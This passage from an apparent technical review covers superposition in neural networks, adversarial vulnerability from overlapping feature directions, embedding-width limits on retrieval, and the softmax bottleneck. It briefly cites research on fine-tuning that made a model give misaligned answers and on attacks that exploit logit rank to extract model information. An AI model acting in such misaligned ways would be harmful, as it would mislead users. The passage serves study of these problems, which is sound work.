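Shi and colleagues also report that each input in that experiment used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another, the network's largest output switched to the other input in every pair they tested. The simple solution's error, measured in fourth powers, was 28 times the network's. The network's outputs were only about 81 per cent as large as they should have been, so the computation was approximate.

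This experiment is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, at least in one small network. It also shows that the outcome can depend on the error measure. Language models usually train on the probability they give to the next token, not on either of these measures, so we can't tell from this experiment which solution they find.

### What the bounds assume

The results differ in how much they take for granted about the network and its features:

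| Result | What it covers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| At least e^(dε²/4) directions fit | Some arrangement of directions | None about the network, but training may not find the arrangement |
| Nearly k² dimensions for linear readout (Garg and colleagues) | Every choice of directions and linear readouts | Activations are a weighted sum of feature directions; every combination of k features must be readable |
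| About n²/log n computed features (Adler and Shavit) | Every network design with limited depth and precision | The network must be able to perform any task in the family |
| Interference of √(k/d), and width proportional to k log m (Vompa) | Typical combinations | Random directions, unrelated to which features are active |
| Constructions for computing ANDs | Some choice of weights | Features that are on or off, with few on at once |

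The number of bits in a layer's activations limits how many inputs it can distinguish, whatever its features are like. A layer with 4,096 activations of 16 bits each can distinguish at most 2^65,536 inputs. This limit is far too loose to be useful, since recording which 26 of a million features are on takes only about 430 of the 65,536 bits.

The more useful estimate, √(k/d), assumes that overlaps between features cancel. With 26 active features in 4,096 dimensions, it predicts interference of about 0.08. If each of the 26 overlapped the direction being read by 0.05 with the same sign, the interference would be 1.3, more than the signal from a fully active feature. Features that occur together in text, such as "Christmas" and "December", may well have similar directions. If the activations vary mainly in a few hundred directions, d should also be smaller.

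Sparsity is also an assumption. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

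## What does superposition predict about trained networks?

The estimate that k active features cause interference of about √(k/d) in a layer with d dimensions assumes that the features' directions are random and independent of which features are active together. This need not hold in a trained network, because training adjusts the directions to reduce a loss that depends on which features occur together.

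### Overlap that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied real text with features known in advance. Each feature records whether one of 10,000 frequent words occurs in a passage of Wikipedia. The network resembles the toy model of the previous section. It compresses the 10,000 zeros and ones into m numbers and reconstructs the value of word i as

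ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ),

where xᵢ is 1 if word i is present, wᵢ is its direction, bᵢ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other words. In the usual account this sum is only noise for the ReLU to remove. But "December" and "Christmas" often occur together. If their directions overlap positively, the presence of "December" counts as evidence for "Christmas".

As an extreme case, suppose the passages, measured from their average, lay exactly in a subspace of 1,000 dimensions. A network with m = 1,000 could then reconstruct them perfectly by projecting onto that subspace, without a ReLU. The squared lengths of the 10,000 directions would add up to 1,000, so on average only a tenth of each reconstructed value would come from the word itself and the rest from other words. If the network instead used a ReLU to filter out interference, the directions would need lengths of about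 1, and their squared lengths would add up to about 10,000. A penalty on large weights therefore favours the kind of overlap that helps reconstruction, and so does a narrow layer.

The trained networks showed the expected pattern, although real text only roughly fits into so few dimensions. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when training penalized large weights. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August.

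The network relied almost entirely on context to reconstruct some words. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In 81 per cent of the real passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction. When the same context appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative constant suppressed the false positive.

Filtering was still the more common mechanism. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words could be read linearly (with at least half their variance explained), while another 4,073 needed the ReLU. The formula √(k/d) poorly predicts interference between words that occur together, because training determines the signs of their overlaps.

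### Related meanings in language models

A bag-of-words network is much simpler than a language model. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, looked for similar structure in Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They built 32 directions for scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, averaging the difference in activations over ten pairs of opposites for each direction.

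If the 32 directions were random, they would be nearly perpendicular, and their first three principal components would hold about a tenth of their variance. The actual share was more than 45 per cent in the smaller model and more than 33 per cent in the larger one. The overlaps also matched human associations, since two directions tended to have a positive cosine when people's ratings of words on those qualities, such as beauty and softness, rose together.

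These overlaps can arise even if the model's basic features are all perpendicular. Suppose a model has three perpendicular features, "pleasant", "pretty" and "soft to the touch". If the beautiful–ugly direction is the sum of "pleasant" and "pretty", and the soft–hard direction is the sum of "pleasant" and "soft to the touch", their cosine is 0.5 because both include "pleasant". The scales are also not a random sample of what a model represents. They came from psychological surveys, in which people's ratings are known to follow a few underlying dimensions.

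The overlaps do affect behaviour. Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word's activations along the direction for one scale and asked the model to rate the word on the other scales. Each rating shifted roughly in proportion to the cosine between that scale's direction and the one they had pushed along. These shifts were smaller in the larger model, but so was the shift on the targeted scale.

Fine-tuning may have similar side effects. Minegishi and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues, argue that strengthening one feature also strengthens features that overlap with it. When they removed the half of a fine-tuning set closest to toxic features, a 2-billion-parameter model's misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57. Removing the same number of examples at random helped less, but filtering the examples with a language model worked about as well.

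### Circles and curves

Networks represent some properties with more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the circular part of a layer's activations had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 small also had clean circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can use it.

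The bag-of-words experiment suggests a competing explanation for the months, that they are twelve correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into too few dimensions. Circles and maps can also appear without any correlation between inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative positions of pairs of US cities, with every pair appearing only once. The network learned each city's coordinates, because subtracting coordinates solves the task. Keeping only the directions that carried the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing those directions lowered it to 22 per cent. One can distinguish the two cases by checking whether the shape reflects which features occur together.

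Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced a curve that a language model uses. Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue text with a fixed line width, which requires it to track the number of characters in the current line. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, with 95 per cent of their variance in six dimensions. Replacing an activation's component in those six dimensions with the component for another count changed where the model broke the line.

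Viewed as 150 features in six dimensions, these counts are arranged very differently from random directions. Random directions in six dimensions typically overlap by 0.41, so the count 42 would interfere with 120 as much as with 43. On the curve, neighbouring counts have similar vectors and distant ones are easier to tell apart, so errors are mostly small. Probes trained to read the count were off by about five characters.

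None of this refutes the idea that many features are single directions. A sparse autoencoder is a program that learns a list of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. If the directions came only from the program's settings, lists of different lengths should have little in common. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on two text-embedding models. About 70 per cent of the directions in lists of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger list, up to the largest of 131,072 directions. Their theory requires that no sparse combination of features nearly cancels out. Both random and structured directions can meet this condition, so the result is evidence for sparse features but not for a random arrangement of them.

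### Averages over many pairs

The random picture is better at predicting the average squared overlap over all pairs of features, which is about 1/m for random unit vectors in m dimensions. For n features, no arrangement can make this average lower than (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use this to explain why wider language models have lower loss. In their version of the toy model, some features are more frequent than others, and an adjustable penalty on the lengths of the feature vectors controls how many features the network represents. They compare two regimes:

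- **Weak superposition.** The network represents the most frequent features and ignores the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as m^−(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 per cent.
- **Strong superposition.** The network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference. An active feature shifts the reading of another by their overlap, so the squared error is proportional to 1/m. Doubling the width halves the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies. If frequencies fall very steeply, the exponent instead approaches 2(α − 1).

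This law can hold even in a network whose features are far from random. For unit vectors, the average squared overlap, including each vector's overlap with itself, is exactly one divided by their participation ratio (calculated without subtracting the mean). Clustering related features lowers this ratio and increases interference, but the loss still falls as 1/m as long as the ratio grows in proportion to the width.

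Liu and colleagues compared the prediction with four families of open language models. Shi and colleagues report that the loss was inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The comparison treats each token as a feature and covers only the output layer, which turns activations into scores for the next token. Wider models usually have more layers too, so width may not account for the whole fall in loss. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't show that interference causes the loss or how features are arranged in the middle of a network.

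### Typical and worst-case interference

Networks may tolerate interference on ordinary inputs but still be vulnerable to an attacker who can choose the worst combination of features. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions holds 32,000 features in random directions, and we read one of them by projecting the activations onto its direction. We then change all the other features by small amounts whose squares add up to 1.

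If the amounts are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the reading shifts by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The worst mix changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with the one being read, so every contribution has the same sign. The reading then shifts by the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps, which is about √(32,000/4,096), or 2.8. That is nearly three times the signal from a fully active feature, although each feature typically changes by only about 0.006.

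The total number of features hardly affects typical interference, but worst-case interference grows as the square root of that number. The mechanism is the same as in the linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, with features in place of pixels.

The worst mix in this calculation moves the activations by a distance of about 3, almost straight along the direction being read. Moving the activations that far could do the same damage in a layer with no superposition, so the calculation does not yet show that networks are easy to fool. Superposition adds a weakness only if changing the input can easily change thousands of features slightly, which depends on the earlier layers.

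### A task with a known answer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which the attacker controls the features directly. Each of k classes has its own group of inputs between 0 and 1, most of them zero, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear map E compresses the inputs into m numbers, and a second linear map turns these into k scores. The networks were more than 95 per cent accurate with m smaller than k.

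The correct class is easy to calculate after any change to the input, so Stevinson and colleagues could count an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one. Under the definitions used in some of the impossibility theorems, correct answers can count as failures.

The best attack follows from the geometry. Let w_a and w_b be the directions from which the network reads the scores of classes a and b. If an attacker changes the input by δ, the lead of b over a grows by

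δ · Eᵀ(w_b − w_a).

An input change δ of fixed Euclidean length raises class b's score relative to class a's the most when δ points along Eᵀ(w_b − w_a). The trained networks encoded each class's inputs in the m numbers along nearly the same direction they used to read its score. The attack therefore changes the inputs of any class c roughly in proportion to w_c · (w_b − w_a), including those of other classes whose directions are not orthogonal to w_b − w_a.

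Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in a plane, where classes 1 and 2 have the vectors w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). If w₃ lies halfway between them, an attack that turns class 1 into class 2 doesn't affect the inputs of class 3. If w₃ instead points along (1, −1), the same attack strongly reduces those inputs. Both networks represent three classes in two dimensions, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine the attack.

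Gradient-based attacks had an average cosine of 0.97 with the predicted direction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions had a cosine of about 0. But in a linear network, a gradient attack should follow this formula whether or not the directions overlap, so the close match confirms the form of the attack but doesn't show that overlap makes it possible.

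Varying the width is a better test of that. With one dimension per class, the networks learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Increasing the number of classes per dimension reduced robust accuracy:

| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

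Part of this fall may instead occur because the two largest totals are often closer together when there are more classes. Narrower networks also can't calculate the totals exactly, while networks with one dimension per class can, which leaves an attacker no errors to find. The experiment shows that compression creates adversarial examples in this task through overlapping directions.

### Why attacks might transfer

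An adversarial example made for one network often fools another. A possible reason is that rotating all the directions inside a network leaves Eᵀ(w_b − w_a) unchanged, so two networks whose directions form the same angles have the same best attacks.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tended to be active together. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. Linking the classes in pairs raised the rate to 33 per cent. When the classes formed a cycle, with neighbours often active together, almost all networks learned the same arrangement and 98 per cent of attacks transferred. This is good evidence that correlations in the data can produce shared weaknesses, at least in networks this simple.

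### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

The same team then trained vision transformers, which apply the usual design of language models to images. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack, they measured how much the pixel changes shifted each class's score and compared these shifts with the pattern expected from the overlaps between class directions. They excluded the original and target classes, where agreement would be automatic.

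On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100. Two other network designs showed similar trends. Without a narrow layer, increasing the penalty on large weights also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79, as the number of directions holding 95 per cent of the variance fell from 29 to 6.

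These correlations show that overlap shapes the side effects of an attack. They are partly built in, because the scores are linear functions of the numbers in the narrow layer. When that layer has only two numbers, a push towards one class almost inevitably moves the other classes' scores in the expected pattern.

If crowded class directions were the main reason for the attacks' success, a wider layer should help. It barely did:

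| Dimensions for 10 classes | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Accuracy under attack (2/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

As the layer widened from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between class directions, ignoring sign, fell from 0.61 to 0.12. The share of correctly classified pictures that withstood the attack also fell, from about 20 to 15 per cent. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the capacity lost to compression does not by itself explain the networks' fragility. The figures are also evidence against crowding in the last layer as the main cause. Features in earlier layers could still be crowded, but this experiment did not measure them.

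Ordinary networks support the same conclusion. A standard ResNet-50 reads 1,000 ImageNet classes from 2,048 dimensions, so its class directions could all be perpendicular, yet Sutton and colleagues' attacks succeeded on 94 per cent of the pictures they tried. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability in their experiments, not that it is necessary. They expect it to matter most when a network's capacity is limited.

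### Changing superposition and robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They first used the toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. To vary the amount of superposition, they trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity, then attacked each by making changes to its inputs that were a tenth as long as the average input.

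The error caused by the attack generally rose with the number of features per dimension. It dipped when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs, probably because each feature then overlapped with only one other. The number of features therefore doesn't fully determine the risk, as the three-class example also suggests.

Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse effect by training the toy networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks represented fewer features than ordinary networks did at the same sparsity, and in one pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. Some robust networks were harder to attack than expected from their number of features, so adversarial training seems to change the arrangement of features as well as their number.

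Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in ResNet-18 indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the network with different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign that those networks have less superposition, and say they have no other explanation.

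If adversarial training makes activations vary in fewer directions, a sum of a few directions will reconstruct them better, whether or not their features overlap. In the extreme case, eight directions would perfectly reconstruct activations that vary along only eight perpendicular axes, with no superposition.

Attacked pictures also activated more of the autoencoders' directions. In the last stage of ResNet-18, the average number active rose from 126 to 351 under a strong attack that takes many small steps. We would expect this if the attack nudged many features at once. But the autoencoders had learned to describe ordinary pictures and may need more directions for unfamiliar activations. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues raised the average only to 128.

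### Evidence from large models

Studies of trained networks disagree even about the direction of the effect. Shi and colleagues contrast Gorton and Lewis's results with those of Bereska and colleagues, who estimated the number of features from how evenly activity is spread over an autoencoder's directions. By that measure, adversarial training can increase the number of features if the network has spare capacity. Both studies rely on sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

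The explanation for transfer may also apply less to strong models. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100 per cent. Its class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that varied between training runs. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 placed similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together in every run.

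Shi and colleagues found no study of a trained network that lists the features recoverable from a layer and compares their number with the number of dimensions in that layer. They also found no method that reduces superposition in a network of fixed size while preserving its performance. Researchers therefore cannot run the most direct test, which is to reduce superposition in a large model, leave everything else unchanged, and measure whether the model becomes harder to fool.

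## Does the width of an embedding limit what a model can output or retrieve?

If a model scores items by taking the inner product of two vectors with d numbers each, the table of all its scores has rank at most d, meaning that at most d of its rows are linearly independent. Language models score possible next tokens this way, and search engines often score documents this way. Unlike most of the arguments so far, this limit holds however the inputs, features or weights are distributed, and however the model is trained.

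No training method can remove a limit set by embedding width. But the limit matters only if a task requires an output or retrieval result that it rules out, and if nothing else would already prevent the model from producing that result. Even when a theorem proves that the limit exists, measurements are needed to show that it restricts models at the sizes in use.

### Ranking documents

An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, and the number of coordinates in that vector is the embedding's width. A search program computes the vectors of all documents in advance. When a query arrives, a model turns it into a vector too, and the program returns the k documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query vector.

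With an embedding width of 1, each document and each query is a single number. A positive query ranks the documents from largest to smallest, and a negative query reverses that order. If three documents have different numbers, the middle one can never come first.

To analyse larger cases, write a plus sign where a document is relevant to a query and a minus sign where it isn't:

| | Document A | Document B | Document C |
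|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | + | − | − |
| Query 2 | − | + | − |
| Query 3 | − | − | + |

The sign rank of this table is the lowest rank of any table of numbers with the same signs. Rank 1 is too low, because the rows of a rank-1 table are multiples of one another, so any two rows would have identical or opposite signs. Rank 2 is enough, because if the three document vectors are 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1 and each query has the same vector as its document, each query scores 1 with its own document and −0.5 with the other two.

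Weller, Boratko and colleagues proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) that the width needed to rank all relevant documents first is either the sign rank of the table showing which documents are relevant to which queries, or one less. With four documents and one query for each, the sign rank is 3, but two dimensions are enough for the ranking. If the documents sit at the corners of a square and each query sits at the same corner as its document, each query scores 1 with its own document and 0, 0 and −1 with the others. Some tables have an arbitrarily high sign rank, so for every width there is a search task that no embedding of that width can perform.

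### How many documents fit?

Weller and colleagues then studied a demanding task in which every pair of documents is the right answer to some query. They left out the language model and let gradient descent adjust the query and document vectors directly, using the correct answers. For each width, they added documents until the program no longer found a perfect solution:

| Width | Documents at which the search failed | |
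|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | measured |
| 12 | 47 | measured |
| 45 | 626 | measured |
| 1,024 | 4 million | extrapolated |
| 4,096 | 250 million | extrapolated |

Weller and colleagues extrapolated the values from a cubic curve fitted to widths of 4 to 45. They concluded from these values that even the widest embeddings cannot represent every pair of documents in a web-scale collection.

But a failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists, and in this case one does. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, point out that 2k dimensions are enough for all sets of up to k documents, however many documents there are. For pairs, four dimensions are enough:

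1. Give each document a different number t and the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴).
2. For a query whose answers are the documents numbered a and b, take the expression −(t − a)²(t − b)². It is zero for those two documents and negative for all others.
3. Multiply the expression out. The coefficients of t, t², t³ and t⁴ form the query vector. The constant term that remains is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

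If all vectors must have length 1, as in the experiment, the construction needs one more dimension. Five dimensions are therefore enough for any number of documents, but gradient descent in five dimensions failed at 14 documents.

The choice of loss explains much of the failure. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, which compares the scores of the relevant documents with those of all other documents. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) with a sigmoid loss, which treats each pair of query and document separately. Training then succeeded at widths close to five, almost regardless of the number of documents. The extrapolated figures therefore reflect the limits of one training method, and geometry alone allows much smaller widths.

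### How large a lead?

The four-dimensional solution is useless in practice. Suppose documents are numbered from 1 to 50,000, and a query should return the last two. Their scores are only 4 points higher than document 49,998's, but calculating each score requires adding terms larger than 10¹⁸. A standard 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits, so rounding errors would be much larger than the 4-point difference.

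A more realistic theorem therefore requires every relevant document to lead every irrelevant one by some minimum amount. In a later version of their paper, Weller and colleagues call this lead 2γ and give all vectors length 1. Queries with different answers must then be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere. If every set of k documents is the answer to some query, the width must be at least

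ln(number of sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

For a million documents and a lead of 0.2, this gives a minimum width of 12 for pairs, 52 for sets of 10, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Embeddings for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, so the minimum for sets of 1,000 looks like a serious obstacle.

However, Wang and colleagues calculated in the conference version of their paper that the lead can't exceed about 1/√k at any width if the collection is much larger than k. That limit is about 0.1 for sets of 100 and 0.03 for sets of 1,000. The figures of 425 and 3,296 are therefore for a task that is impossible at any width.

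For leads that are possible, Bangachev and colleagues proved that a width proportional to k log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient to get a lead of the order of 1/√k with n documents. The required width thus grows only logarithmically with the size of the collection. (The constants in their proof are too large to give a useful width for a real collection.)

People also need only a few of the possible sets in real searches. Weller and colleagues give the example of QUEST, a test collection with 3,357 queries and 325,000 documents, which can form about 7 × 10⁹¹ different sets of 20. They expect users to need more of these sets as search instructions combine more conditions with "and" and "or".

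### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a collection called LIMIT to test real embedding models. It contains 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, such as quokkas or apples. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two profiles are relevant. All the answers come from the same 46 profiles, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of these profiles. A smaller version contains only those 46.

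The scores below are recall, the share of relevant profiles that the program returned:

| Model | Width | Recall in the top 100 of 50,000 | Recall in the top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM 7B | 4,096 | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embed | 3,072 | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 8.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 Embed | 4,096 | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Snowflake Arctic L | 1,024 | 3.3% | 19.4% |
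| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | word matching | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The task is easy for a system that reads the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly. BM25 does well because the queries and profiles use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the smaller collection with synonyms, BM25's score fell by almost 90 per cent.

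Weller and colleagues present the low scores as an illustration of the dimension limit, partly because truncating the vectors lowers the scores further. Promptriever's recall in the top 100 falls from 18.9 per cent at full width to 0.1 per cent at 32 dimensions. But truncation also discards whatever information the model stored in the other coordinates. When Weller and colleagues trained a 32-dimensional model on the test queries themselves, it reached 100 per cent on the same measure.

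A simple construction shows that these models have enough dimensions for LIMIT, which uses 1,850 different likes. In 4,096 dimensions, each like can have its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and a profile's vector can be the sum of the directions for its 48 likes. A query for "quokkas" then scores exactly 1 with every profile that includes quokkas and 0 with the rest. At 1,024 dimensions, the directions have to overlap. If they are random, an average of about 26 irrelevant profiles would rank ahead of a relevant one, according to the interference formula for superposition, so most relevant profiles would still be in the top 100. The actual 1,024-dimensional model found 3.3 per cent of them.

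The evidence is even clearer on the smaller collection. Directly optimized vectors solved it in 12 dimensions, but none of the single-vector models, with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, got much more than half of the answers right, so they fail well before they reach the proved limit.

### What stops the embedding models?

S. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested several other explanations in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*. Some of the likes in LIMIT have similar meanings, such as "iced tea" and "black tea", and many consist of several tokens. Replacing them with unrelated single-token nouns raised a single-vector model's top-10 recall only from about 1 to 3 per cent. Fine-tuning on part of LIMIT raised it to about 40 per cent, but the fine-tuned models' recall on MS MARCO, an ordinary search collection, fell by more than 40 per cent.

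Weller and colleagues had got only 2.8 per cent from fine-tuning, but they trained on different likes from those in the test. The 40 per cent is also less impressive if the same 46 profiles supplied the answers in both training and testing, because a model that had learned only which 46 profiles those were, and guessed among them, would get 22 per cent of the right answers in its top 10.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested directly whether width was the obstacle. They took 20 search datasets, including LIMIT, and kept the document vectors from an existing model. For each query, they then used the correct answers to search for the best possible query vector by optimization. These vectors achieved at least 95 per cent recall on nearly all the datasets, even with a small model of width 768. The main exception was a dataset in which a typical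 query has more than 500 relevant documents. Trained models, which have to compute the query vector from the text, rarely exceeded 50 per cent recall.

This is strong evidence that width doesn't limit retrieval on these datasets. It is weaker evidence that the main difficulty lies in encoding the query, as Wikum and colleagues emphasize, because meaningless document vectors could pass the same test. If 500,000 documents had random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, a query vector equal to the sum of any two would score about 1 with both and at most about 0.25 with the others. A high ceiling therefore doesn't show that the documents are arranged in a way a model could learn to use.

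Learning seems to be the problem. On BRIGHT, a set of difficult questions, two fine-tuned models averaged 96 and 98 per cent recall on training queries but only 15 and 25 per cent on new ones. On LIMIT, one of these models learned the training queries perfectly but found only 6.8 per cent of the answers to new queries, compared with the 4.3 per cent it would have found by guessing among the 46 profiles.

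Models that keep one vector per token do much better. They score a document by matching each query token to the most similar document token, then adding up the similarity scores. After fine-tuning, such a model found 99.8 per cent of the answers to new LIMIT queries.

Several vectors are also provably better than one for some tasks. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of search tasks in which single vectors must be exponentially large to rank every relevant document first, while sets of vectors can stay reasonably small. Single-vector models do badly on ANDOR, the paper's benchmark, and fine-tuning barely helps. But they do badly on LIMIT too, where width isn't the cause, so low scores on ANDOR alone can't show that the exponential limit is responsible.

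### Choosing the next token

The last step of a language model resembles a search over its vocabulary. The model turns the text so far into a vector h with d numbers, and every token has its own vector w. The token's score, or logit, is the inner product of h and w. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

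Suppose we write a model's logits for many texts in a table, with one row per text and one column per token. If the model has width d, the rank of the table is at most d. The log-probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant in each row, so their rank is at most d + 1, as *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains. If the true log-probabilities of text have a higher rank, no model of width d can match them exactly. Yang and colleagues described this limit, called the softmax bottleneck, in 2018. For Llama 2 7B, the table of log-probabilities has 32,000 columns but a rank of at most 4,097.

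Someone who can only query a model can still detect the low rank. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) cites attacks that exploit it to extract information about such models.

A low rank doesn't necessarily restrict which token ranks first. In two dimensions, we can space 1,000 token vectors evenly around a circle. If h points at one of them, that token has the highest logit, so any token can rank first. If we make h long enough, we can give that token a probability of 99 per cent.

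But the other probabilities would be badly wrong. Suppose the remaining 1 per cent should be shared equally among the other 999 tokens. The two-dimensional model gives nearly all of it to the two neighbours of the most probable token on the circle, and almost nothing to the tokens on the far side. The bottleneck would not affect a program that always picks the most probable token, but it would seriously affect one that samples tokens according to their probabilities.

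### Tokens that can never win

Whether every token can come first depends on where the token vectors lie. Take four tokens at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and a fifth at (0.2, 0.1). The fifth vector is a weighted average of the corners, with weights of 0.33, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.27. Its logit is therefore the same weighted average of the corners' logits, whatever h is. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one corner always scores at least as high as the fifth token.

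The same is true in any number of dimensions for a token inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Sampling can still produce such a token, but with probability at most one half.

A point can easily fall inside the convex hull of many others in two dimensions, but this is much harder in high dimensions. Suppose a model has a width of 768 and 50,000 tokens with random vectors of length 1. If h also has length 1 and points in the direction of one token's vector, that token's logit is 1 and the largest of the others is about 0.15. A token with a much shorter vector could still have the largest logit, provided its vector was longer than about 0.15.

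Trained token vectors aren't random, so this calculation can't establish whether real models have tokens that can never be the top choice. Grivas and colleagues checked 150 public language and translation models in 2022 and found such tokens in 13 of them. These tokens were so rare that they were unlikely to affect the models' quality.

### Does the softmax bottleneck bind?

The limit on whole probability distributions may matter more. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites several studies as evidence that the bottleneck partly restricts what models can express in practice. For example, some small language models get worse late in training, which Godey and colleagues (2024) attributed to a mismatch between the models' width and the high rank of the distribution they have to learn. The problem appeared in models with fewer than about 1,000 dimensions, well below the 4,096 of Llama 2 7B.

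A small width may also harm training. The error signal for each prediction contains one number per token in the vocabulary, and the output layer compresses it to d numbers before passing it back to the rest of the network. *Lost in Backpropagation* argues that the bottleneck is therefore partly an optimization problem, so a model might learn poorly even if it is wide enough to represent the right answer.

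*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure the limit on representation separately from other sources of error. The method counts which tokens follow given pieces of text in the training data, then searches for the logit table of rank 2,560 that best matches these frequencies. That rank is the width of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the table doesn't have to come from a network. The bottleneck can cause no more error than remains in the best table, so any further error in the model must have another cause.

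## Do distances and likelihoods stop being informative in high dimensions?

Search by embeddings relies on distances, but people have long warned that distances in many dimensions are nearly all the same. They have also warned that a network must always extrapolate, and that a model never produces the most probable inputs. Each warning is based on a correct theorem, but only some of the predicted failures occur.

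### When all distances are nearly equal

Two random points in a 3,072-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 are about 22.6 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.24. If we compare one such point with 50,000 others, the nearest is roughly 21.7 away and the farthest 23.5, a difference so small that it seems to matter little which one is nearest.

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general version. They considered the distances from a random query to a fixed number of random data points, raised each distance to a fixed power, and divided it by the average. If the variance of this ratio tends to zero as the dimension grows, the farthest point ends up at almost the same distance as the nearest. This is because the ratio averages 1, so it approaches 1 for each data point as its variance shrinks, and with a fixed number of points it does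 so for all of them together.

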